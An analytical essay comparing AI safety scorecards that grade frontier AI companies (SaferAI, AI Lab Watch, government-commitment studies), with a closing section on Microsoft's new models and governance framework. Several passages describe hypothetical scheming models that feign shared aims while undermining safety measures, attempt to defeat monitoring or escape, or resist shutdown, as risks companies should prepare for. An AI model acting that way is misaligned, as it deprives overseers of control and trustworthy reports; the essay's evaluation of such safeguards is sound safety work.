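Most scorecards place Google DeepMind above Meta, but SaferAI puts Meta a point ahead. Meta gains most from writing out threat scenarios. In one, a model breaks into a well-protected corporate network, carrying out the whole attack without human help. Meta also names an ability that would make this possible, reliably solving complex hacking challenges at a professional level, so readers can see what a test should look for. Meta scored 41% for this kind of risk modelling and Google DeepMind 13%, a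 difference that gives Meta 2.7 points in the overall score.

Google DeepMind gets 2.5 of those points back for covering known risks better. It was the only company to include all four risk areas SaferAI suggests. It also does better on safeguards and on the security levels that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers praised.

The rest of the difference has a lot to do with how much discretion the companies keep over halting development. METR counted Google DeepMind among the companies with conditions for halting, but its survey recorded only whether such conditions exist. SaferAI also considers how binding they are, and gave Google DeepMind 10% and Meta 50%, which gives Meta another 1.3 points. Even Meta's commitment is limited, because it applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" an attack. If a competitor had already released an equally dangerous model, Meta could argue that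 its own was no longer unique.

Stelling and colleagues also illustrate Google DeepMind's discretion with its statement that its safety measures "may be updated if deemed necessary". This is a poor example because they discuss it under a criterion on which both companies scored 50%.

Meta's lead over Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, is also partly due to rounding. The totals recalculated from the individual marks are about 20.8% for Meta and 20.4% for Google DeepMind.

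The researchers say their ratings differ from other scorecards because the others also consider safety research and system cards. That explains the overall rankings well, but not the Future of Life Institute's grades for safety frameworks alone, where the panel used SaferAI's own indicators and still gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. The panel considered evidence up to June 2026, by which time some of the frameworks had changed, and its members chose their own weights. Either difference could have reversed such a small gap, so the two companies' written frameworks are best regarded as tied.

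### The peer ceiling

No company scored above 34%, so SaferAI's standard may seem unrealistic. To address this, the researchers calculated a "peer ceiling" by taking the highest mark that any of the twelve companies received on each criterion and combining these marks using the usual weights. The ceiling was 54%, so a company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would score three times the median and 20 percentage points more than Anthropic.

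Some of the best practices come from companies that few people consider leaders in AI safety. Amazon has the most detailed security measures, including the encryption standards it uses, and the chipmaker NVIDIA promises regular safety drills. The researchers regard five companies as the frontier, including xAI but not Microsoft, and 16 of the 65 top marks went only to companies outside that group.

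The ceiling is 75% for governance but 39% for risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow risk committees and audits from banking or aviation but mostly haven't, whereas the methods for measuring and limiting the risks of frontier AI may not exist yet. If so, a low governance score is harder to excuse than a low risk analysis score.

The ceiling shows only that at least one company has been willing to write down each promise, not that a single company could keep all of them. Amazon or NVIDIA may also find it easier to make ambitious promises about dangerous models because they are less likely to build such models soon.

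SaferAI also has a conflict of interest, because it helped write the framework of G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, and then graded it. G42 came third of the twelve with 24%, ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The researchers disclose their role, and SaferAI scores every company against fixed criteria, so G42's marks don't directly affect those of the five companies. G42 alone holds the top mark on three criteria, but removing it would lower the ceiling by only about 1.5 points.

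One of those three marks still raises a slight doubt. G42 got 90% for promising annual external audits of its compliance, along with outside advice on its tests and safeguards. Anthropic got 75% for its roughly annual outside reviews and lost marks because they cover only procedure, although G42's promised audits would also verify only compliance. The difference may be justified, but an assessor with no connection to G42 would be better placed to judge.

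### Promises, practice and judgement

SaferAI gives credit for a promise whether or not the company keeps it, and a company with strong internal practices but a vague framework will score badly. Stelling and colleagues accept both points but reply that their criteria cover things a company ought to make public. Detailed commitments can expose a company to legal action, and they see that exposure as what accountability means.

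The reply is convincing if a framework is meant to let outsiders hold a company to its word, but less convincing if the aim is to find out which company is safest. Under laws such as California's SB 53, a company also risks a fine for violating its own framework, which gives it a reason to write "may" instead of "will", even if it intends to act. SaferAI would lower its score for doing so, which usefully discourages vague commitments but means that a falling score could reflect legal caution as well as weaker safety.

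The scores also don't measure whether a commitment is any good. A company could define its thresholds clearly but set them too high to catch a dangerous model, or hire auditors who lack the expertise. The researchers say they would need internal documents to detect such problems.

The marks also depend on judgement. An evidence sheet from the Future of Life Institute (2025) for its July 2025 index contains governance scores based on SaferAI's criteria and weights. OpenAI has 50% for its incident escalation procedures in that sheet, but 25% in the study. Anthropic's score for naming who is responsible for each risk is 25% in the sheet and 50% in the study. Each company had the same framework in force for both assessments. A 25-point change on one of these criteria moves the overall score by about 0.4 points, roughly the gap between Meta and Google DeepMind. OpenAI would need many reductions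 of that size to fall to Meta's level.

A more basic objection is that aviation and nuclear power may be the wrong models for AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a field with little stable scientific consensus, where most AI-specific standards were designed for narrower systems. But it warns that frontier developers' practices often conflict with established risk management and may undermine it. SaferAI acknowledges that its standard is aspirational. The low totals are therefore weak evidence of negligence, but they show how far the companies' written commitments fall short of what regulators expect in other dangerous industries.

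In a separate assessment in April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, compared Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta with a set of high-priority practices for managing the risks of general-purpose AI. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), they found that the companies followed these practices to varying degrees, and called for stronger documentation and controls in areas such as risk assessment and the management of models after release. SaferAI found weaknesses in the same areas. Nine of its twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, scored 10% or less for having a process to spot new types of risk once a model is in use, while Meta scored 50%. eWeek reports no scores or ranking from Berkeley, so the assessment supports SaferAI's criticism of the industry but not its ranking of the companies.

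## AI Lab Watch: a scorecard for extreme risk alone

Zach Stein-Perlman's scorecard, AI Lab Watch, grades what companies do as well as what they write, but it counts only work on extreme risk. In July 2025 Anthropic came first with 27%, followed by Google DeepMind with 21%, OpenAI with 17%, Meta with 5% and Microsoft with 3%.

The scores have not been updated since September 2025, when Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site. All the models that the Future of Life Institute's panel assessed in 2026 were released after that.

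### One person's project

Stein-Perlman launched the site on 30 April 2024 as an unfunded test version with no institution behind it, and asked for help finding one. The first version graded all five companies in categories including risk assessment, training, deployment, security, internal governance and alignment research. OpenAI and Anthropic were the least bad, as a commenter on *Introducing AI Lab Watch* put it, and Microsoft got 1% for risk assessment.

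In the same discussion, Stein-Perlman described the scorecard he would have built to attract public attention. It would have used criteria that more people could accept and put less emphasis on existential risk, recognised experts would have done the scoring, and a credible organisation would have published it. He expected someone else to make one soon. The Future of Life Institute's index, which has an expert panel and domains on privacy and lobbying, fits much of that description.

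He replaced the first version on 26 May 2025, redoing the content from scratch and adding xAI and DeepSeek. OpenAI ranks behind Google DeepMind in the new version, but this doesn't show that OpenAI got worse, because the criteria changed. At the same time, AI Lab Watch announced a sister site that examines companies' tests for dangerous capabilities.

In his final notice, Stein-Perlman says he may return to the scorecard or hand it to someone else. He had revised some scores over the summer, raising Meta's for risk assessment from 1% to 6%, for example, and OpenAI's for preventing misuse from 5% to 9%. At the July weights, these revisions would change each of the five companies' totals by at most about a point.

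### Seven categories and a weighted sum

The 2025 version has seven categories:

- Risk assessment covers tests for dangerous capabilities, including experiments on how much a model helps people do harm. Companies should also prepare to check whether a model will behave well when the stakes are high.
- Scheming risk prevention covers preparation for models that pretend to share their developer's aims while undermining safety measures to gain power.
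- Boosting safety research covers research on extreme risks that a company publishes, and the mentoring and access to models that it gives outside researchers.
- Misuse prevention covers safeguards against catastrophic misuse of models that customers reach through a company's servers.
- Preparation for extreme security covers plans to protect model weights and code from the world's most capable hackers, including state agencies.
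- Risk information sharing covers what a company discloses about incidents, risks and capabilities.
- Planning covers what a company would do if dangerous capabilities arrived soon and safety turned out to be difficult.

AI Lab Watch gave these scores on 13 July 2025:

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% |
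| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 15% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Risk information sharing | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 0% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Overall | 100% | 27% | 21% | 17% | 5% | 3% |

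The overall score is a weighted sum. Each category score counts in proportion to its weight, so Anthropic's 44% for risk assessment, at a weight of 27%, adds 11.88 points. The full calculation for Anthropic is:

| Category | Weight × score | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 0.27 × 44 | 11.88 |
| Scheming risk prevention | 0.21 × 3 | 0.63 |
| Boosting safety research | 0.14 × 68 | 9.52 |
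| Misuse prevention | 0.12 × 12 | 1.44 |
| Preparation for extreme security | 0.12 × 3 | 0.36 |
| Risk information sharing | 0.08 × 35 | 2.80 |
| Planning | 0.06 × 14 | 0.84 |
| Total | | 27.47 |

The total rounds to the published 27%. The same calculation gives 21.0 for Google DeepMind, 17.4 for OpenAI, 4.6 for Meta and 2.9 for Microsoft, which also match the published scores.

Risk assessment and safety research account for 41% of the weight but about three quarters or more of every company's points. Meta and Microsoft get most of their small totals from safety research alone. Open weights may have helped Meta in that category, where companies earn points for giving outside researchers deep access to models.

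Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind comes from tests, published research, misuse safeguards and disclosure. Google DeepMind scored higher on scheming, security and planning, three of the four categories that deal mainly with preparing for future systems. These categories, together with research, also put Google DeepMind ahead of OpenAI, although OpenAI ranks higher in the Future of Life Institute's index and SaferAI's ratings. OpenAI did better than Google DeepMind on risk assessment and disclosure, but scored zero on security and planning.

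Stein-Perlman weights each category based on how important he thinks the subject currently is for safety and how much his criteria can reveal about it. A low weight therefore doesn't necessarily mean he considers the subject unimportant. Security, for example, is hard to judge from public information, which may be why he gives it less than half the weight of risk assessment even though he regards it as crucial.

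### Why the scores are so low

Many of the criteria assess whether a company is preparing for AI much more capable than the models it sold in 2025. Scheming, misuse and security together carry 45% of the weight, and the highest score any company got in any of the three was Anthropic's 12% for misuse. A company could have sensible safeguards for its existing products and still score close to zero.

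AI Lab Watch's *What AI companies should do*, an essay from October 2024, sets out much of the thinking behind this standard. Stein-Perlman wants companies to test whether their models have the skills needed for scheming. Before a model could plausibly scheme, a company should be ready to monitor its work and should check whether the monitoring would still work if the model tried to defeat it. It should also place the model in simulations where it has a chance to escape. If a company catches a model scheming, it should tell everyone and either pause deployment or go on high alert.

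Much of the concern is about models working inside the company. A model that helps write the company's code may have access to its computers and to the weights of other models, so it could do damage that a customer's chatbot could not. In July 2025, Google DeepMind scored 8% for preparing for this risk, Anthropic scored 3%, and OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and DeepSeek each scored 2%.

By 2026 OpenAI was monitoring its internal coding agents, as the scheming category requires, so its 2% score poorly reflects its current practice.

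The security standard is equally demanding. Stein-Perlman uses RAND's scale of security levels, on which level 5 is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. By his reading in June 2025, companies' published policies reached only level 3 or 4, even for very powerful AI. AI Lab Watch went through three of them:

- OpenAI's "High" standard sounded to him like level 2 or slightly better, and didn't specify which attackers it should stop. OpenAI had yet to define a stricter "Critical" standard.
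- Google DeepMind recommended levels ranging from about 2 to 4, with level 4 for AI that could do research with almost no human involvement. It gave few details and repeatedly called these measures recommendations.
- Anthropic said that it had already implemented a standard that protects against most attackers. The standard excluded state programmes that specifically target the company, as well as some insiders. Anthropic promised protection against states at a later stage but hadn't specified how it would provide it.

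Stein-Perlman particularly criticized Anthropic's exception for insiders, which the company added shortly before the standard took effect. An outside hacker can often take over an employee's account, so a company vulnerable to many insiders is also vulnerable to many outsiders.

He doesn't expect companies to operate at level 5 yet, but he wants them to be able to switch to extreme security within about three months. The burden could be heavy but should be bearable, and his example is $10 billion to set it up, another $10 billion a year and a 75% slowdown in research. Companies would have to start early because some of the work is physical, such as building or refitting data centres, and he thinks it would take at least a couple of years. In October 2024 he thought that AI dangerous enough to need this protection could plausibly appear as early as 2027.

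A near-zero score therefore means that a company had no credible public plan to withstand a determined attack by a major state. It doesn't prove that the company's security was careless. Companies lacked such plans partly because one that adopted level 5 alone would fall behind its rivals. Stein-Perlman accepts that strong security requires coordination, but he argues that a responsible company should make the preparations alone because the gain in safety outweighs the downsides.

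The planning category is more open to dispute. The essay's preferred plan is to build AI systems trustworthy enough to take over difficult decisions from people before anyone builds far more powerful ones, allowing five to ten years for this while the US government stops anyone from racing ahead. Stein-Perlman considers it a bad plan to solve AI safety first and then hand control to a democratic process, because somebody else would probably build superintelligence in the meantime. Many people who take extreme risk seriously could disagree, and a company with a different strategy might reasonably object to being marked against the essay's plan. The category has a weight of only 6%, so this would have little effect on the total.

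Anthropic's leading score in risk assessment was only 44%, even though companies were already doing a lot in this area. A company can run many tests and still lose marks for what it concludes from them. In June 2025, AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published test results without explaining why the results showed that a model was safe. Models often did well on tests of biological and hacking knowledge, yet the companies concluded that the models weren't too dangerous. Stein-Perlman also thought that the companies failed to draw out their models' full abilities and disclosed too little for outsiders to tell how much this mattered.

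### Hendrycks's objections

The most detailed criticism of the 2024 version came from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. He thought the site claimed to cover extreme risks but was mostly about rogue AI (AI that escapes human control). To him, the risk assessment criteria seemed to prioritize scheming over biological weapons. In the training category, a company got twice as many points for having someone work on scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI whose work people can't easily check) as for red teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws). Hendrycks considered red teaming much easier to assess and thought the site counted oversight research again in two other categories.

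Stein-Perlman called the feedback very helpful and said he weakly agreed with it overall, though he mentioned some factual disagreements without listing them. The 2025 version makes its priorities easier to see by putting scheming and misuse in separate categories with visible weights. It still gives scheming 21% and misuse 12%, so a reader who worries mainly about terrorists with biological weapons would have reason to distrust the totals.

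Hendrycks also thought the security scores looked backwards, because large technology companies have spent years protecting valuable data. He was the commenter who rated Google's security above OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Stein-Perlman shared that impression but couldn't score it. When he asked for suggestions, Hendrycks pointed out that Google uses physical security keys for logins, while other companies didn't do even this reliably, but said it was unclear what a good checklist would look like.

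The 2025 version partly avoids this problem by focusing more narrowly on preparation for attacks by the most capable states, so good everyday security earns little credit. Still, Microsoft and Google run some of the world's largest cloud services, and Microsoft's 0% doesn't reflect that experience, which would probably help both companies reach the higher standard.

Hendrycks was surprised that Microsoft scored 1% for risk assessment, because all the companies had signed the White House commitments, which include checking models for dangers. This is one of his weaker points, since in the same comment he criticised the site for giving points for voluntary promises, which he called easily breakable. Microsoft still had 1% in the 2025 version.

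Hendrycks had a better case on governance. The 2024 version gave companies credit for whistleblower policies and for not using agreements that stop former staff from criticising them, but none for having a chief risk officer or an internal audit committee. Hendrycks argued that older companies such as Microsoft and Google have more checks on what their leaders can do alone. SaferAI later gave Microsoft credit for some of these checks. Stein-Perlman's rebuilt scorecard has no governance category for either kind of safeguard.

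Hendrycks thought the deployment category penalised open weights as such, although Meta had held back some image and video models because of deepfakes. Another commenter, who had advised on the site, agreed that this was a mistake. Some of the required safeguards, such as checking customers' identities, are impossible once anyone can download a model, and they may be unnecessary for a weak one. Stein-Perlman accepted that the criteria were flawed but didn't think fixing them would change any company's score. Hendrycks also objected that the site overlooked dozens of Meta papers on alignment. In the 2025 version, Meta's best score by far is 28% for research.

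One of his objections favoured OpenAI rather than the large technology companies. He thought the site should have given OpenAI credit for promising 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI more capable than people. Stein-Perlman replied that the promise covered only 20% of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, spread over four years, which might be a small amount by 2027. Hendrycks said that OpenAI employees outside the team had complained that the team had too much computing power. OpenAI disbanded the team later that month, and another commenter asked whether OpenAI's alignment score should now fall to zero.

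Finally, Hendrycks wanted to score how companies behave towards legislation, which he thought might separate them better than anything on the site. His organisation had co-sponsored SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, and had found some companies much more hostile to it than others. By July 2024, Stein-Perlman had announced a page on companies' policy advocacy in *AI Lab Watch*, but he never made the subject a category in the scorecard. In a September 2025 issue of his newsletter, listed in Reletter's *AI Lab Watch* entry, he argued that all the US frontier developers oppose strong regulation to varying degrees.

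### "The words more than the numbers"

Stein-Perlman writes on the site, "I endorse the words more than the numbers", and describes the weights and many of the scores as largely judgement calls. When he relaunched the scorecard, Zac Hatfield-Dodds asked in a comment on *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* why it displayed so many numbers if its author doubted them. Stein-Perlman replied that the numbers were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute. He thought more cautious formats would leave out real information.

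One of the site's designers defended the numbers more modestly, as a way to help readers find their way through a large amount of text. Readers can go straight to the cells where companies differ most or where scores are unusually low, then click on a cell to see the details behind its score. For example, a reader who sees that Google DeepMind scored 26% for planning and OpenAI scored zero can go on to read about both companies' plans and compare them.

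Another commenter, Anders Lindström, called the percentages silly because they rested on guesswork, and asked what a score of 37%, 50% or 100% would mean. A company would score 100% if it fully met every criterion on Stein-Perlman's list, but Stein-Perlman says that the list is incomplete and that some important things are hard to measure. A score of 50% is harder to interpret, because a company could reach it by half-meeting every criterion or by fully meeting some and ignoring the rest.

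## Scores for keeping promises to governments, and Microsoft's uneven record

Microsoft came last of the five companies on AI Lab Watch, with 3%, and on SaferAI's ratings, with 18%. But it scored about 75% in two studies that compared companies with what governments had asked of them:

| Company | UK recommended practices (2023) | White House commitments (evidence to end of 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 80% |
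| OpenAI | 74% | 83% |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 77% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 73% |
| Meta | 48% | 67% |

The UK figures are based on what companies had written in their policies, and the White House figures on evidence that they had acted. The White House study also assessed Google as a whole, not just Google DeepMind.

### Company policies and the UK's 42 practices

On 27 October 2023, the UK government published its 42 recommended practices, and the five companies and Amazon released their safety policies. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues compared the policies with the recommended practices for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre in Cambridge.

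A policy earned 2 points for each practice it met, 1 for each it might meet and 0 for each it failed to meet, for a maximum of 84. At least two of the fifteen researchers checked each score. Anthropic's 82% was a B on the review's scale. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI got a C, and Meta got an F. Each point was worth 1.2 percentage points, so Microsoft led OpenAI by about one point, the difference between "maybe meets" and "meets" on one practice.

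Anthropic did well largely because it was the only company that had published what the government called a responsible capability scaling policy, an early name for a safety framework. Most of the points it lost were for training data, apparently because it thought the government was asking only about data from users. Most of the points Meta lost were for protecting model weights and preventing misuse. Both are much harder for a company that releases open weights, since it can't monitor or withdraw a model that people have downloaded.

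The reviewers called Microsoft's security controls excellent but wanted a stronger commitment to measures such as requiring more than one person to authorise access to model weights. Microsoft's main weakness was capability scaling, where it had no plan of its own for dangerous capabilities and referred instead to a policy that OpenAI was still writing. It still scored 75% overall because it did well in most of the other eight categories on the government's list.

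Some practices were also easy to meet. All six companies got full marks for conducting research to advance AI safety, and the reviewers suspected the government had worded this practice too vaguely. But no company met the recommendation to prepare for worst-case misuse, for example by being able to withdraw a model quickly.

Stein-Perlman was one of the fifteen reviewers. About six months later he launched AI Lab Watch, where he gave Microsoft 1% for risk assessment. The contrast therefore has more to do with different standards than with graders disagreeing about the company.

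### The White House commitments

Sixteen companies made the eight White House commitments. All five companies here signed in July 2023, and Wang and colleagues scored them as follows:

| Commitment | Indicators | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack their own models to find dangers (red-teaming) | 3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 33% | 67% |
| Share information on risks with companies and governments | 4 | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
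| Protect model weights | 3 | 67% | 67% | 33% | 67% | 0% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Report capabilities, limits and risks publicly | 7 | 100% | 71% | 86% | 71% | 71% |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 50% | 75% | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Help address society's greatest challenges | 3 | 0% | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
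| Share of all 30 indicators met | 30 | 80% | 83% | 77% | 73% | 67% |

The researchers took each indicator from the wording of the commitments. They used an AI search tool to help find the companies' own publications, and ignored leaks and news reports. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed on 76% of the 480 marks. All four authors discussed the rest. They blame much of the disagreement on the commitments' vague wording.

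OpenAI met 25 indicators and Anthropic 24. OpenAI's lead comes entirely from the last commitment, which covers research on problems such as climate change, training for students and workers, and helping citizens understand AI. OpenAI met two of these three indicators and Anthropic met none. On the other seven commitments, Anthropic met 24 of 27 indicators and OpenAI met 23. OpenAI's first place is therefore weak evidence that it manages extreme risk better than Anthropic.

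OpenAI and Anthropic stood out on two indicators that matter more for extreme risk. They were the only companies to show red-teaming for all the dangers named in the commitments, including biological weapons and models that copy themselves. They alone also got credit for sharing information with government, because they had agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

Microsoft's position depends partly on how one adds up the marks. It trails Google by one indicator out of 30, but is slightly ahead, 74% to 72%, if every commitment counts equally regardless of how many indicators it has.

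The study's scoring is generous in some places. Companies that made no audio or image models got full credit for marking such content. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps even if a company's other actions undermined those steps. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

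### Weak results on model weights

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, one of the eight commitments. They had promised to store weights in a secure environment, limit access to staff who need it and run a programme to detect insider threats. Eleven of the sixteen companies, including Meta, got no credit for any of these measures.

Microsoft and OpenAI described secure research environments and access controls, but no insider threat programme. Anthropic described secure storage and an insider threat programme, but got no credit for limiting access to the staff who need it. Google got credit only for limiting access.

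Wang and colleagues give the average score for this commitment as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. The difference comes from Palantir, a data analytics company, which has 0% in the text but 100% in the table of scores. The lower average is probably correct, because the text describes Anthropic as the only company with an insider risk programme. The error doesn't affect the five companies' scores.

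A low score here doesn't prove that a company has poor security. The researchers acknowledge that publishing every detail could help attackers, and that some companies may keep their practices secret for this reason. But at least one company disclosed each of the three measures, so the others could probably say more without much risk. Meta is a special case because it released the weights of its Llama models, although the promise also covered its unreleased weights.

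The White House study borrowed its approach from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual scorecard with 100 indicators. According to Wang and colleagues, the index covers the data and computing power behind a model, the model's capabilities and risks, and its distribution and effects on society. It measures disclosure rather than safety, so a company could earn a high score and still release a dangerous model.

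### Why Microsoft's scores vary so much

Microsoft's score falls from about 75% in the White House study to 18% from SaferAI and 3% from AI Lab Watch, partly because the last two grade every company more harshly. The fall is smaller when measured against the leader's score, but still large. Microsoft got almost nine tenths of the leader's score in the White House study, about half of Anthropic's from SaferAI, and only about a tenth of Anthropic's from AI Lab Watch.

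One possible explanation is that promises made by many companies are easier to keep. All five companies met the same 13 of the 30 White House indicators, including joining a forum on AI safety and reporting what their models can do, and these alone gave each company 43 percentage points. Similarly, METR looked for nine common elements in safety frameworks, such as capability thresholds and conditions for halting development, and found all nine in each of the five companies' frameworks. SaferAI graded the quality of such elements as well as their presence, and its scores for the same companies ranged from 18% to 34%.

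The White House results allow a rough test of this explanation. Ten indicators seem most closely related to extreme risk: the three on red-teaming, the three on model weights, and those on sharing information with government, publishing safety evaluations, reporting adversarial tests and advancing safety research. OpenAI and Anthropic each met nine of the ten, Microsoft and Google met five, and Meta met four. Leaving out the broader promises would therefore lower Microsoft's score to about 50%, still far above 3%, though someone else might choose a slightly different ten.

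Scores also depend on the standard set for each promise, most clearly in computer security. The UK reviewers called Microsoft's controls excellent, the White House study gave it 67% for protecting weights, and AI Lab Watch gave it 0% for preparing for extreme security. These judgements are compatible because a company can restrict access to its models, as Microsoft says it does, without having a plan to stop the best hackers working for a major state.

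Another explanation is that Microsoft relied on OpenAI's models. According to Gizmodo's *Microsoft Is Exploiting Legal Fears to Sell Its Powerful New AI Model*, Microsoft depended heavily on OpenAI for its AI work until August 2025, when it introduced the first models it had developed entirely in-house. AI Lab Watch had published Microsoft's 3% score a month earlier. OpenAI did much of the testing of the models Microsoft sold, so graders gave OpenAI the credit.

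Microsoft's reliance on OpenAI is a partial excuse at best. Microsoft could have tested OpenAI's models itself before putting them in its products, and published the results. Its reliance on OpenAI also doesn't explain the 18% from SaferAI, which graded a document Microsoft wrote about its own procedures. Microsoft did badly there mainly because it wrote little about how dangerous capabilities could lead to harm.

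Microsoft probably scored 3% because it published little testing or research on extreme risk. The White House study found no adequate evidence that it had used outside red-teamers, covered all the named dangers in its red-teaming or reported safety evaluations. AI Lab Watch used a different method and reached a similar conclusion, giving Microsoft 1% for risk assessment and 15% for safety research, the two categories where the other companies earned most of their points.

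Microsoft does publish a good deal about responsible AI more generally. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, for instance, includes a case study on the safe release of its image models. Such work can prevent harm, but it reveals little about whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

Microsoft's lack of published work probably explains most of its gap with the leaders on AI Lab Watch, and its dependence on OpenAI probably explains some of that lack. The gap was so small in the two government studies because the promises were easier to keep.

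### Microsoft's new frontier models

Microsoft is now building its own frontier models, so its dependence on OpenAI is becoming a weaker excuse. A revised agreement between the companies lets Microsoft compete directly with OpenAI, according to *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026). In June 2026, Microsoft announced models including MAI-Thinking-1, its first reasoning model (TechRadar, *We need an AI that places humanity first*).

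By July, Microsoft had begun to replace OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with its own in some app features (Stan, 2026, *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps*). Ali Farhadi, who leads Microsoft's Superintelligence team, described self-sufficiency as a long-term mission in an interview with Foley (2026, *Microsoft 2.5*).

In October Microsoft announced MAI-Base-2, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which it uses 80 billion at a time. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, told employees that it outperformed the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and had needed a quarter of the computing power to train, 凤凰网 reported. A base model is what the first stage of training produces, before a developer turns it into a product.

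Seven more models followed on 17 November. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) reports that one of them, MAI Cyber 2 Flash, beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a cybersecurity benchmark at less than 2% of the cost per task. Another, MAI Code 2, comes within 2% of GPT-6.1 Sol on coding quality and costs about 60% less. Microsoft markets the cyber model for defence, but finding software flaws also helps attackers. The scores in the two government studies don't account for any of these models, and neither do Microsoft's scores of 18% and 3%.

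### The Frontier Governance Framework

Microsoft's policy for testing such models is the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which it first published in February 2025 and revised a year later. SaferAI's 18% score is for the original version.

Microsoft first tests its most advanced models on benchmarks of general abilities, such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering. It runs these tests during and after pre-training, after later training and before release, then at least every six months. If a model shows frontier capabilities, testers assess it more deeply, trying to draw out its full abilities and rating each dangerous capability as low, medium, high or critical.

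Microsoft may release a model rated low or medium with appropriate safeguards. If the rating is high or critical, Microsoft must add protections and test again until the risk is medium or lower. If it can't, it promises to pause development and deployment. Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision on release.

The thresholds are stated in words, but some are fairly specific. A model is "high" for autonomy if it can do several days' worth of general human work alone, or the vast majority of coding tasks at an expert's level. It is "critical" if it can fully automate AI research and development at a fraction of the human labour cost. MAI Code 2's results make the "high" threshold relevant to a product Microsoft already sells.

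The 2026 revision added loss of control and harmful manipulation to the list of tracked dangers, bringing it to five. This improved the written policy, but Microsoft has not set thresholds for either danger. Microsoft says it is still researching how to test for them and how much risk to accept. Its promise to pause therefore has no defined trigger yet for the danger that AI Lab Watch weights most heavily after risk assessment.

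Microsoft's pause commitment doesn't mention competitors' actions, but it leaves some room for judgement. When Microsoft assesses a model, it considers how much the model adds to the danger from existing tools, including open-weight models. As with Meta's commitment, a pause could therefore become less likely if a rival released an equally dangerous model. There is a sensible argument for this, since withholding the second model might prevent little harm. But if several companies reasoned this way, they could still increase the total risk.

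The framework also leaves a gap for models from other developers. Microsoft applies its initial assessment to a third-party model only if Microsoft fine-tunes it using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. A lightly adapted OpenAI model in Copilot would fall below that threshold. Microsoft's general AI governance programme would still apply, but customers would depend mostly on OpenAI to test for extreme risks.

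### The draft code of conduct

The framework governs Microsoft's decisions, while Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* describes how its models should behave. The company published the code as a draft for public consultation in September 2026. The draft puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). The draft requires models to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

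These rules address loss of control more directly than the framework does. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so it can't be evidence of how the models the company released in 2026 behave. Microsoft intends a revised version to guide development from 2027. Even after training models on the rules, it would need to show that they follow them under pressure, for example when a shutdown would stop them from completing a task.

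The code fits the company's stated goal of "humanist superintelligence". In Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman describes advanced systems that tend to be specialised and work within limits, and rejects unlimited, highly autonomous systems. The November announcement promotes models cheap enough to run agents around the clock on real engineering work. The two aims may be compatible, but only if the agents stay within their limits while working with little supervision.

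Microsoft made a similar promise in July 2023, when it went beyond the shared White House commitments and promised safety practices that would keep its high-risk models "within human control" (Microsoft, 2023). Wang and colleagues scored only the shared commitments, so their 73% doesn't measure whether Microsoft kept this one.

### What would settle Microsoft's position

Existing scores support placing Microsoft below Anthropic on extreme risk, and probably below OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but they don't show whether it belongs above or below Meta. Microsoft beat Meta in both government studies, by 27 points in the UK review and 7 in the White House study. Meta leads by 3 points in SaferAI's ratings and 2 on AI Lab Watch, which are more relevant to extreme risk. Those leads are weak evidence, though, because they are small and both companies have since released new models and revised their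 frameworks.

The most useful new evidence would be full test reports for Microsoft's strongest models. Microsoft promises in its framework to publish information about each model's capabilities and limitations, the relevant evaluations and the model's risk classification. A grader would want to know whether MAI Cyber 2 Flash reached the "high" level for cyberattacks before Microsoft added safeguards, how hard the testers tried to draw out its abilities, and which safeguards lowered the rating. A grader would have the same questions about MAI Code 2's rating for autonomy.

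Outside testing would make those reports more credible. Microsoft says that where the risk calls for it, qualified third parties test the model or review Microsoft's own tests. Direct testing would be more informative, especially if the testers could publish their findings without Microsoft's approval. Graders would also need to see thresholds for loss of control and evidence that Microsoft monitors the AI agents it uses internally.

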